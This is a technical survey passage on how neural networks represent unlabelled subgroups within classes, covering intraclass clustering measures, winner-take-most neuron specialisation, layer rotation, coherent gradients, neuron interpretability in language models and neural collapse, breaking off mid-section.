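A ResNet-18 experiment tested for a similar effect, using images from an earlier study of simplicity bias. Each image has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training set, the digit always matches the class of the photograph, so every car, for example, appears with a 1. In the test set, the pairing is random. The network can therefore fit the training labels by reading the digit and ignoring the photograph.

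At several points during training, Tsoy and Konstantinov froze the network and took its last-layer features for the test images. They then trained a linear readout (logistic regression) on these features to predict the photograph's class. Its accuracy on held-out images peaked at about 45%, while a readout trained to predict the digit reached about 99%. A network trained on the photographs alone with the same recipe reached about 90%.

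With a light penalty on large weights, the readout's accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the readout's weights became about 50 times as large as those of the penalised readout.

This difference suggests that the last layer still contained information about the photographs, but much more faintly. Tsoy and Konstantinov rescaled the features to the same overall size at every checkpoint, so if the digit features grew, everything else became relatively smaller. When a feature shrinks to a fiftieth of its former size, a readout needs a weight 50 times as large to produce the same output, which makes a penalty on the squared weight 2,500 times as large. Even a light penalty can then outweigh the benefit of using the feature.

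Whether late training removes a feature depends partly on how someone tries to recover it. An unrestricted readout can still use a faint feature, but the large weights it needs to do so will also amplify any noise added to the features. Fine-tuning with weight decay, or for only a few steps, would probably use the feature less.

The experiment does not establish that the XOR mechanism caused the decline. Neural collapse, which also shrinks differences within a class late in training, could have a similar effect on the last layer. The network's initial weights were also 1/32 of the usual size, to match the theory. In further tests with ordinary initial weights, or with digits that did not always match the class, the network still relied mainly on the digits.

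Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping early or using a lazier form of training when a network will later have to adapt to new data. They acknowledge that both may reduce accuracy on data like the training set. In Soudry and colleagues' experiment, for example, validation error fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 9.1% at epoch 400.

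## Measuring whether classifiers separate groups that were never labelled

If a network learns to label both roses and tulips "flower", its loss doesn't directly reward it for telling them apart. A perfect classifier could map every flower to the same point, and late in training the last layer does get closer to doing so. The hidden layers may still respond differently to roses and tulips. In *Intraclass clustering*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021) used four measures to look for such differences and tested whether the networks that show them most also generalise best. Carbonnelle added a fifth measure in the thesis that proposed the natural clustering prior.

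Nobody knows the true clusters in a collection of photographs, so the main experiments use the 100 finer classes of CIFAR-100, here called subclasses, as a substitute. The researchers train a network only on the dataset's 20 superclasses, then use the subclass labels to check what it separates.

### Five measures of separation

The measure c₁ looks for single neurons that pick out a subclass. It uses a neuron's pre-activation, which is its weighted sum before the ReLU. If μ is the mean of this number over a group of images and σ is its standard deviation, then the neuron's selectivity for roses is

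(μ(roses) − μ(other flowers)) / (σ(roses) + σ(other flowers))

For each subclass, c₁ averages the selectivity of the k most selective neurons in the network, with k = 30 in the main experiments. It then takes the median of these averages over all subclasses.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation averages 2 for roses and 0 for other flowers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Its selectivity is 2. A threshold at 1 is two standard deviations from each average, so it would sort about 98% of each group correctly if the values follow a bell curve.

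The measure c₃ needs no subclass labels. For each neuron and class, it compares the spread of the pre-activation within the class with its spread over the whole dataset:

σ(class) / σ(all images)

It averages the k highest ratios for each class, then averages over classes. A ratio above 1 means that the neuron's response varies more within the class than across the dataset. If the neuron in the example responds to all other images as it does to the other flowers, and roses make up a fifth of the flowers and 1% of the dataset, its ratio for "flower" is about 1.75. A neuron that averages 2 for every kind of flower and 0 for everything else has a ratio of about 0.75. One neuron from the experiments had a ratio of 2.47.

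The other three measures apply similar ideas to whole layers or to the network's output:

- c₂ uses the silhouette score, a standard measure of clustering. It is high if images lie closer to their own subclass than to the other subclasses of the same superclass, judged by a layer's activations.
- c₄ is the counterpart of c₃ for layers. It compares how much the distances between pairs of images vary within a class and in the whole dataset.
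- c₀, the measure added in the thesis, needs only the network's predictions. It blends two training images of the same superclass in different proportions and records how far the predicted probability of that superclass drops along the way. If the network has put roses and tulips in separate clusters, the drop should be larger between a rose and a tulip than between two roses.

### Ranking more than 500 models

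Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer trained 192 Wide ResNets on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, another 192 on the 100 ordinary classes, and 144 VGG networks (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10. The models differed in eight hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. Most models reached nearly 100% training accuracy, so differences in their test accuracy came from generalisation, not from how well they fitted the training set.

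They compared each measure with generalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They calculated the correlation separately for variations in each of the eight hyperparameters and averaged the results, so a measure could not score well overall by tracking only one influential hyperparameter.

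They compared their measures with four versions of sharpness, or how easily small changes to the weights raise the loss. Sharpness measures had been the most promising family in an earlier large comparison by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues. The table gives the correlations for the networks trained on superclasses.

| Hyperparameter varied | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | Sharpness (range of four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
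| Learning rate | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Batch size | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.94 |
| Weight decay | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.17 to 0.48 |
| Optimiser (SGD or Adam) | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.71 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.86 | −0.05 to 0.60 |
| Data augmentation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.58 to 0.42 |
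| Width | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.44 | −0.03 to 0.69 |
| Depth | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | −0.09 to 0.72 |
| **Average** | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.47 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.73 means the two rankings agree on about 86% of pairs, and 0.47 means about 74%. The measure based only on predictions, c₀, did little better than sharpness. On the other two sets of models, which have no subclass labels, c₃ scored 0.82 and 0.84 and c₄ scored 0.76 and 0.70. The best sharpness measure scored 0.48 on CIFAR-100 and 0.68 on CIFAR-10.

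Very few neurons are enough to make this prediction. Using only the most selective neuron for each subclass, c₁ still scored 0.69, although these networks have between 1,920 and 2,880 neurons. In one network with 82.31% test accuracy, a neuron gradually came to separate rockets from the other vehicles in their superclass, although it had not been trained to recognise them. But few subclasses had such a selective neuron. For rays, the subclass with the median selectivity, the separation from other fish was much weaker.

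The measures generally rose from the early layers to the later ones, so generic features such as edges and colours do not fully explain the separation. In the layer just before the output, c₃ and c₄ fell sharply, probably because the images of each class were drawing together there. c₁ and c₂, which compare subclasses only with each other, did not show this fall.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also followed three models through training. The differences between models that generalised well and badly arose mostly early in training. The measures rose most when training accuracy did, in the first few epochs and again when the learning rate dropped at epoch 150. Three models are too few to establish when separation usually develops, but this timing suggests that learning the broad labels helps to produce it.

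### Separation or a common cause

Correlations calculated for one hyperparameter at a time don't establish that separating subclasses improves generalisation, because the hyperparameter may affect both. Data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, is the clearest example. Its perfect score means that it always raised both the measure and the test performance, which could happen even if neither influenced the other. Augmentation also accounts for part of the advantage over sharpness. Without that row, c₁ to c₄ average 0.66 to 0.69 and the sharpness measures average 0.41 to 0.55.

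The choice of measures may also have inflated the scores. Carbonnelle lists correlation with generalisation as one of the design principles, and chose some details, such as the median in c₀ and the rescaling of neurons in c₄, partly because they improved that correlation. The sharpness measures received some adjustments as well. When batch size was varied, one sharpness measure scored 0.94, well above every clustering measure.

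It is also unclear how well the measures capture clusters. People chose the CIFAR-100 subclasses, and a network might instead group flowers by colour or background. The variance measures are even less specific, because c₃ can be high for a neuron whose response varies smoothly with brightness and forms no distinct groups. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer suggest that testing whether a neuron's responses form two peaks might give a better measure. Finally, all the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the correlations provide no direct evidence about OOD generalisation.

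A more direct test is to train a network to separate the subclasses and see whether it then does better on the broad classes. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks, one on broad labels and one on finer labels. They summed the second network's probabilities within each broad class, so that both networks gave predictions for the same classes.

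The finer labels helped when there were few training images relative to the number of weights. With more images or fewer neurons, training directly on the broad labels was often better, because the harder task of separating the subclasses interfered with fitting the broad labels.

Whether finer labels helped also depended on how the subclasses were grouped. They never helped when the task was to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, because that task doesn't require the boundary between cats and dogs. The network does need that boundary if one class combines cats with trucks and the other combines dogs with cars. Finer labels consistently helped in the task where the broad and fine boundaries overlapped most.

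Separating subclasses is therefore not always useful. By this reasoning, the boundary between roses and tulips should matter little for recognising flowers. But the networks in the correlation study were much larger, and Pirovano and colleagues found finer labels most helpful in large networks. The experiment also imposes the separation through labels, which may affect networks differently from separation that develops without them.

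### Recognising macaques after training on monkeys

Other experiments support the claim that separation occurs, even if it does not cause good generalisation. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes merged into 127 broader ones. They then tested whether its features could distinguish the original classes that had been merged. For each image, they found the nearest images in feature space and checked whether these belonged to the same original class. For a macaque, for example, the nearest images should be of other macaques, not just other monkeys.

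Accuracy on this test was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 classes. The features also transferred well to other tasks. After further training on object detection, the network scored 55.5, compared with 58.3 for one first trained on all 1,000 classes and 41.3 for one that started from random weights. On a task with 397 kinds of scene, the corresponding scores were 48.7, 52.2 and 35.7.

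Nearest-neighbour accuracy can be high without distinct clusters, because it requires only that some similar images lie close by. The result shows that a network can keep fine distinctions that its labels ignore, but not that it sorts images into groups. Huh and colleagues tested only one architecture.

They found a related limit when they trained networks on fine classes and examined broader ones. The networks tended to confuse mammals with other mammals and birds with other birds, but showed no such pattern for tools or home appliances, whose members look less alike. This fits the idea that networks group images by shared visual features, and means a subclass defined by meaning may be a poor stand-in for a visual cluster.

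Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on as few as two classes. They made the labels by splitting the images at the median along each of the main directions of variation in a pretrained network's features. Three splits give eight classes. They then compared the trained networks with 4.7 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out.

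A network trained on eight classes matched these judgments better than one trained on 1,000 classes, and did so for 82% of the 1,854 objects. It also grouped the objects into broad categories such as animals, food and vehicles, although its labels did not name these categories and it had not trained on these images. The pretrained network could have passed some of this structure on through the labels. But a network trained on eight handmade classes, one for each combination of natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also matched the judgments better than the network trained on 1,000 classes.

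When Mehta and Bonner formed classes from raw pixel values, the networks resembled recordings from the visual cortex less than an untrained network did. The successful networks are better evidence for broad categories than for fine ones, because animals and vehicles are about as broad as the eight training classes. Mehta and Bonner say that fine recognition clearly requires more than a handful of broad distinctions.

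### Finding hidden subgroups

Separation within a class can expose groups on which a classifier does badly. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses it in a method called GEORGE. The method trains an ordinary classifier, takes the features from its last hidden layer, and clusters them separately for each class, without using subclass labels. Common clustering algorithms often missed small groups, so GEORGE divides the features into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones. It then trains a new classifier to reduce the loss on whichever cluster has the highest loss.

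Sohoni and colleagues tested the clusters by comparing them with subclass labels that the method had not used. The table gives the recall and precision of the best-matching cluster. Recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster, and precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass.

| Class | Hidden subclass | Share of class | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
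| Digits 5 to 9 | The digit 8, made rare | 1.2% | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Water birds | Those on land | 5% | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Land birds | Those on water | 5% | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Blond people | Men | 6% | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Benign skin lesions | Those that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The clusters reached these levels in most or all runs. They usually contained most of the subclass but often mixed it with many other images. Among 1,000 photographs of blond people, for instance, about 60 show men. A cluster with the values in the table would contain about 377 of those photographs, of which 53 would show men.

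Even these rough clusters raised accuracy on the worst subclass, from 63.3% to 76.2% for the birds and from 40.3% to 53.7% for hair colour. The hair-colour classifier reached 89.3% with the true subclass labels, so it did considerably worse with the imprecise clusters. It reached 87.3% when the clusters came from the features of a separate pretrained network instead of its own. The photographs therefore contained the fine distinction, but the hair-colour classifier had not represented it clearly. On the other datasets, the classifier's own features worked better than the pretrained ones.

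In the skin-lesion data, clustering revealed a problem that the overall score did not reflect. The classifier scored 0.957, where 1 means it ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one. But nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to recognise. Without those images the score was 0.922, and for the benign lesions that had needed a biopsy it was 0.875. In 70% of runs, the method found a separate cluster made up mostly of these difficult lesions, but retraining on the clusters did not improve the scores.

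A classifier can separate subclasses in this way and still generalise poorly. If two subclasses had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, because its predictions depend only on the features. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the features separate the two subclasses to some degree. In the bird data, 95% of land birds appear on land and 95% of water birds on water. A network that relies on the background will separate land birds on water from other land birds, and will misclassify many of the land birds on water for the same reason.

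### Clusters without any labels

Networks can also form groups when trained without class labels. In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the data themselves. One common method takes two altered versions of the same image, for example with different crops or colours, and trains the network to give them similar features. The network could do this by giving every image the same features, so the loss also includes a regularisation term that keeps the features varied.

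In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) trained networks in this way on CIFAR-100. To measure clustering, they assigned each image to the class whose average feature vector was nearest. This gave the correct class for about 41% of the training images, compared with 1% for guessing among the 100 classes. When they treated each image's altered versions as a separate class, accuracy was close to 100%.

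The order of learning was partly the reverse of that in supervised networks, which learn broad categories before fine ones. The altered versions of each image clustered together early in training, and this clustering then levelled off. Clustering by class continued to improve, as did the accuracy of linear readouts for both the classes and the 20 superclasses. This makes sense because the loss directly rewards bringing versions of one image together and does not use class labels.

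As a control, Ben-Shaul and colleagues made alternative labels from a classifier's predictions at different stages of its training, which ranged from almost arbitrary at the start to close to the true classes at the end. A linear readout on the self-supervised features predicted the later labels better, and its accuracy on the most arbitrary labels hardly improved as self-supervised training continued. The features therefore separate meaningful groups better than arbitrary ones. *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses this tendency by feeding a model's own clusters back into its training.

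It is less clear why the classes emerge. The loss term that pulls versions of the same image together changed little over most of training, while the regularisation term fell as the readout for classes improved. Ben-Shaul and colleagues conclude that the regularisation term plays a key role, but this evidence is correlational, and they could not explain how a term meant only to keep features varied would group images by class.

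## How single neurons come to specialise in groups within a class

In the correlation study, one neuron learned to distinguish rockets from other vehicles, although rockets had no label of their own. Elsewhere in the thesis, Carbonnelle looks for the process that produces such neurons, using a small network and artificial data with known clusters. In this process, which Carbonnelle calls winner-take-most, a neuron's response grows for the clusters within a class that already excite it most and shrinks for the other clusters in that class.

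### Thirty known clusters

Each input in the artificial dataset is a list of 500 numbers. A cluster's centre has a 1 in five positions and a 0 everywhere else, and no two centres have a 1 in the same position. There are 30 clusters, 15 in each of two classes, with 500 training examples and 200 test examples per cluster. Carbonnelle made each example by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to every number in the centre. The noise vector is typically about 8.9 long, about four times the length of a centre, which is about 2.2.

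A classifier could ignore the clusters, add up the 75 positions in each class, and choose the class with the larger total. The two totals differ by 5 on average, but the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √150 ≈ 4.9, so this rule is right only about 84.6% of the time. A classifier that compared each input with all 30 centres would be right more than 99.9% of the time, because noise in five positions rarely resembles a centre. Separating the clusters therefore raises accuracy by about 15 percentage points, even though the labels only distinguish the two classes.

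The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons without bias terms. It reached 96.1% test accuracy, far above the summing rule.

### Rising and falling clusters

After every training step, Carbonnelle recorded how 50 hidden neurons responded to each training example, and examined the ten with the largest outgoing weights. Each of the ten separated the clusters of one class. The average pre-activation rose for clusters where it was already high and fell for those where it was low. By the end of training, the pre-activations of that class formed two peaks. Some neurons separated clusters of the same class more strongly than they separated the two classes.

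The neuron's response to some positive clusters fell during training, which is puzzling because a stronger response from a neuron with a positive outgoing weight always lowers the loss on positive examples. The recorded gradients had the sign this implies throughout training.

### How hard examples could cause the split

Carbonnelle's explanation starts from the gradient of a single neuron. With labels y of 1 or 0 and predicted probabilities p, gradient flow changes the incoming weights v of a neuron with outgoing weight u according to

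dv/dt = u · Σ (y − p)·x

where the sum runs only over the examples that activate the neuron, because the ReLU blocks the gradient from the rest. If u is positive, each positive example pulls v towards itself and each negative example pushes it away. The strength depends on the error, which is the size of y − p.

Carbonnelle calls an example difficult if its noise makes it resemble the other class more than its own, so that the summing rule would misclassify it. About 15% of the training set, or 2,300 examples, is difficult. At the start, every example has a similar error and the easy ones dominate. As the network learns to classify the easy examples, their errors shrink, while the errors on the difficult ones grow. In the experiment, the loss on difficult examples rose during the first steps. It matched the loss on the easy ones around the sixth step, when some clusters also began to fall.

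A hard negative example contains a weak component of the positive clusters, so pushing v away from it lowers the neuron's response to all of them. Hard positive examples can also lower the response to clusters other than their own, because their noise points against the positive class. A cluster's own examples counter this by pulling v toward the cluster, but only when they activate the neuron. If a cluster rarely activates the neuron, its examples therefore do little to offset the hard ones.

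Carbonnelle makes this argument in words, but a rough calculation suggests it can work with these numbers. The table shows, in arbitrary units, the net push on a neuron's average response to one positive cluster, assuming half the examples in every other cluster activate the neuron.

| Share of the cluster's examples that activate the neuron | All errors 0.5 | Easy 0.2, hard 0.7 | Easy 0.1, hard 0.8 |
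|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +750 | +270 | +105 |
| 30% | +375 | +65 | −45 |
| 10% | +125 | −70 | −145 |

At first every cluster rises. With the errors in the middle column, easy and hard examples contribute about equally to the loss, as they did around the sixth step. By then the least active cluster has started to fall, and the next least active cluster falls later. The calculation ignores how noise affects which examples activate the neuron, so it shows only that the explanation is plausible.

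Once a neuron's response to a positive cluster starts to fall, fewer of the cluster's examples activate the neuron. This weakens the cluster's pull on v, so the response falls further. If the response to a negative cluster rises, more of its examples activate the neuron and push v away, which lowers the response again. This difference would explain why each neuron splits only one class.

A neuron that stops responding to half of its class would be a poor classifier alone. But each neuron starts from different random weights, so another neuron can specialise in the cluster that the first one stops responding to. Carbonnelle describes the result as a divide-and-conquer strategy.

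### Removing the ingredients

Winner-take-most disappeared when Carbonnelle removed the ReLU, reduced the hidden layer to one neuron, or lowered the noise from 0.4 to 0.1. In all three cases, the neurons treated the clusters of a class alike, and test accuracy fell to between 80% and 84%.

That is close to the summing rule's 84.6%. Without the ReLU, or with only one neuron, the network's decision boundary has to be flat, so no training process could have made it use the clusters separately. These two ablations support the claim that separating the clusters improves accuracy, but they don't test whether hard examples cause the separation.

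The low-noise case tests Carbonnelle's explanation more directly. With noise of 0.1, the summing rule fails on only about one example in 44,000, so a training set of 15,000 probably contains no hard examples. The explanation then predicts no winner-take-most, and none occurred. The result also agrees with Li and colleagues' proof that ReLU networks can learn the average direction of each class when its clusters lie at right angles.

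Lowering the noise removes the hard examples, but it also removes almost all the benefit of separating the clusters, because the summing rule is then nearly perfect. A more direct test would keep the noise at 0.4 and delete only the 2,300 hard examples.

The drop in accuracy is harder to explain. On test data with noise of 0.1, a network that treats all the clusters of a class alike should still score close to 100%. A score between 80% and 84% makes sense if the test data kept the original noise of 0.4, but Carbonnelle does not specify which test data the experiment used. If the test noise was 0.4, the test inputs were much noisier than the training inputs, which may explain some of the drop.

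### Less data, more layers and real digits

Carbonnelle also varied the amount of data, the training procedure and the depth of the network. Accuracy and the separation of clusters tended to rise and fall together.

| Training | Test accuracy | Separation within a class |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 examples | 96.1% | Strong |
| 15,000 examples, five hidden layers | 97.68% | In the first three layers and part of the fourth |
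| 1,500 examples | 80.98% | Weak |
| 1,500 examples, with input numbers randomly set to zero half the time | 88.57% | Stronger |
| 1,500 examples, after training on another task | 88.13% | Stronger |

Setting inputs to zero at random is a form of data augmentation. Carbonnelle suggests that it helps by creating hard examples, though it could also reduce overfitting in other ways.

The other task used the same clusters but assigned them to the two classes at random. Its labels therefore could not help with the final task, so the gain must come from what the network had learned about the inputs. This is good evidence that separated clusters can be reused when the labels change. However, the network had seen ten times as many inputs during the earlier training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of winner-take-most from the benefit of more data.

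In the deeper network, several neurons responded to only one cluster in the dataset. With one hidden layer, neurons typically divided a class into winners and losers. The extra layers thus produced neurons more like the one that recognised rockets.

To check the pattern on real images, Carbonnelle merged the handwritten digits 0 to 4 into one class and 5 to 9 into the other. A network with one hidden layer reached 98% test accuracy, and its most influential neurons again separated digits within a class. This specialisation is weaker than having one neuron per digit, which Min and Vidal looked for but did not find in networks trained to distinguish even digits from odd ones.

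Winner-take-most also occurs on the digits, so it does not depend on artificial clusters, but Carbonnelle ran the ablations only on the artificial data. Evidence from larger networks supports only part of the explanation. Carbonnelle cites several studies in which networks learned typical examples before unusual ones, and notes that in one of them accuracy on the most unusual examples fell during the first epochs. This fall suggests that easy and hard examples pull the weights in conflicting directions, but it does not establish that the conflict makes neurons specialise.

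### Layer rotation

The effect also depends on the learning rate. When Carbonnelle trained the five-layer network with a small learning rate, the average responses in the early layers hardly changed, winner-take-most did not appear there, and test accuracy was much lower. Evidently, the effect appears only if the neurons' weights move far enough from their initial values.

Carbonnelle measures this movement by layer rotation. Write all the weights of a layer as one long vector, w₀ at the start of training and w later. The rotation is the cosine distance between them:

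1 − (w₀·w) / (‖w₀‖ ‖w‖)

If a layer's two weights go from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), its rotation is 0.4. If they go from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the rotation is 0, since only the length of the weight vector has changed. A rotation of 1 means that the final weight vector is at right angles to the initial one.

Carbonnelle developed Layca, a variant of SGD that controls how fast each layer rotates. Larger rotations were associated with higher test accuracy, with differences of up to 30% between settings. Rotation also seemed to explain much of the effect of the learning rate, weight decay and adaptive optimisers such as Adam. *Layer rotation* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, reports that the best amount of rotation did not depend on the network. It also describes a preliminary experiment that linked rotation to how fully the intermediate layers had learned their features.

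The connection with clustering is looser. Rotation measures how far a layer's weights have turned but not in which direction, so a layer could rotate a long way without separating any clusters. A network in the lazy regime would barely rotate because its weights hardly change, and the correlation may therefore mainly reflect the general benefit of learning features.

Carbonnelle also used Layca for the winner-take-most experiments because it made the training settings easier to choose. These experiments are therefore less direct evidence about networks trained with ordinary SGD.

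### Coherent gradients

The idea that examples reinforce or oppose one another comes from the coherent gradients hypothesis. Chatterjee (2020) proposed it in *Coherent Gradients* to explain why networks generalise on real data even though they can also fit random labels. Similar examples have similar gradients that add up, so training favours changes that help many examples at once.

Suppose 100 examples each have a gradient with a component of 1 in a direction they all share and a component of 1 in a direction of their own. The average gradient has a component of 1 in the shared direction and 0.01 in each of the others, so the weights initially move 100 times as far in the shared direction as in any one example's own direction. Removing an example leaves the shared component at 1 but eliminates the movement in that example's own direction.

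*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) bases its account of generalisation on this kind of stability. A model that does not depend much on any one training example should do about as well on an example it has not seen. If all the examples' gradients were at right angles to each other, replacing an example would remove the only gradient that lowers the loss on it, so training on the others would not help. This reasoning depends on the path of training, not on any special property of the final solution, so it applies equally if training stops early.

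Carbonnelle objects that the simple version of the argument holds only at the start of training. Once the network gets most examples right, the gradients of those examples shrink, and a minority of hard examples can determine the direction of the next step. Carbonnelle also applies the idea to each neuron separately, because the ReLU determines which examples can reinforce one another within a neuron. He quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski, who found in later measurements that the connection between gradient alignment and generalisation was "complicated".

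The two accounts give rare gradients different roles. Chatterjee found that a modified form of gradient descent greatly reduced overfitting, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* recommends weakening directions that few examples share, for instance by taking a median of the gradients instead of their average. If Carbonnelle is right, the hard examples in the artificial data make the neurons specialise, and suppressing those examples might lower test accuracy. Training the same network with a median of the gradients could test this. Where the hard examples are mostly labelling errors, suppressing them is more likely to help.

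### Neurons with one main job

Recent work on language models has found more specialised neurons than many researchers expected. The older view was that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, because a network has more concepts to represent than neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

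Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. The figure depends on which activations are considered too weak to count and on what counts as one job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. The share also varies between models. For the older GPT-2 XL, Cammarata estimated it at about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

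Studies using other methods have reached similar conclusions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output, not only which inputs activate them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

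In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest, though some mixed unrelated roles. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to break activations into simpler parts.

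These measurements describe trained networks, so they don't show which of many possible ways a neuron came to have one main role. The setting also differs from Carbonnelle's. Language models learn to predict the next word rather than a handful of broad classes, and the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied use a smooth activation function that cuts off the gradient from weakly active inputs less sharply than a ReLU does.

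Cammarata observed that, during training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and believes it explains most neurons that seem to mix concepts. Here the neuron starts responding to additional, related inputs, whereas in winner-take-most a neuron stops responding to part of a class.

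In Carbonnelle's artificial data, the clusters of a class have nothing in common except their label, so a neuron's winners are an arbitrary mixture that depends on its starting weights. In natural data, similar clusters would tend to excite the same neurons from the start, so a neuron's winners would more often be related.

A network's size affects how finely its neurons divide a category. Cammarata trained versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons responded to specific kinds. Winner-take-most also requires several neurons to share a class, but Cammarata's comparison does not test whether hard examples drive the division.

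## Neural collapse and whether finer groups survive it

If a classifier keeps training after it gets every training example right, its last hidden layer gives examples of the same class increasingly similar features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this neural collapse after measuring it in 480 image classifiers across three architectures and seven datasets. If collapse were complete, all images in a "flower" class would have identical features, and the last hidden layer couldn't distinguish roses from tulips. Yet researchers have recovered unlabelled groups from networks that seemed to have collapsed.

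### Four properties and their geometry

Neural collapse consists of four trends:

1. The features of each class converge to their average, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The output weights for each class come to point in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network increasingly assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

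Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties imply the others if the output layer has the largest possible margin. Gradient descent leads to such a layer when the features are fixed.

With three classes, the means point 120 degrees apart, like (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the cosine between any two is −½. For K means of length 1, the squared length of their sum is K plus the cosines of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. The means are centred, so their sum is zero. If all the cosines have the same value c, then

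K + K(K − 1)c = 0 and therefore c = −1/(K − 1)

No arrangement can make the angles between all the means wider, because the squared length of their sum can't be negative. Four means form a tetrahedron, with angles of about 109.5 degrees. With 1,000 means, every pair is just over 90 degrees apart, so the mean for terriers is as far from the mean for spaniels as from the mean for teapots.

Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that an average cosine of −1/(K − 1) is not evidence of this arrangement. Centring alone produces that average whenever the means have equal lengths. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 between the canary and the salmon and between the oak and the rose, and −0.9 between every animal and every plant. The average over the six pairs is −⅓, the same as for a tetrahedron, although the means form two tight groups. Papyan and colleagues also measured how much the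 cosines varied between pairs. This variation shrank towards zero, so their result does not depend on the average.

### Why the loss favours collapse

The standard explanation uses a simplified model in which the last-layer features are free variables. Training can set the features hᵢ of each example to anything, along with the output weights W, in order to minimise

average loss(W·hᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)·(‖W‖² + Σ‖hᵢ‖²)

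Here the loss is cross-entropy, the version of logistic loss for several classes. For any given W, each example's features can be chosen separately to minimise its loss plus the penalty. This minimisation problem is the same for all examples of a class, and the penalty ensures that it has only one solution, so they all get the same features.

The equal angles come from the limit on the size of the features and weights. Suppose there are three classes, their features and output weights all have length 2, and each weight vector points along its class mean. If the classes are all 120 degrees apart, the correct output exceeds each wrong one by 6, and the average loss is 0.0049. If two of the classes are only 90 degrees apart and the third is 135 degrees from both, the average loss is 0.0135. The third class's loss decreases, but by less than the other two classes' losses increase, because the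 loss falls roughly exponentially as the gap between the correct and wrong outputs grows.

The penalty has to cover everything that can change in size. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that if the penalty covers only the output weights, training can shrink them and enlarge the features by the same factor. This lowers the penalty without changing the outputs, so the loss can approach zero without collapse.

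The model ignores the inputs. Two copies of the same photograph with different labels would get different features, and random labels would lead to collapse just as true ones do. The position paper *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) observes that the model is a special case of a linear network. It amounts to the four-item network with a separate input neuron for every training example, so two roses have no more similar inputs than a rose and a tulip. When the classes are balanced, the singular values of the label matrix are all equal, so the linear theory doesn't predict an order in which the network learns them. But in a real network, all the features come from the same weights, and similar images start out with similar features.

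### Ten classes from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether the inputs still affect the features after collapse. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs without regard to meaning, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the usual measures, the features collapsed into five clusters separated by nearly equal angles.

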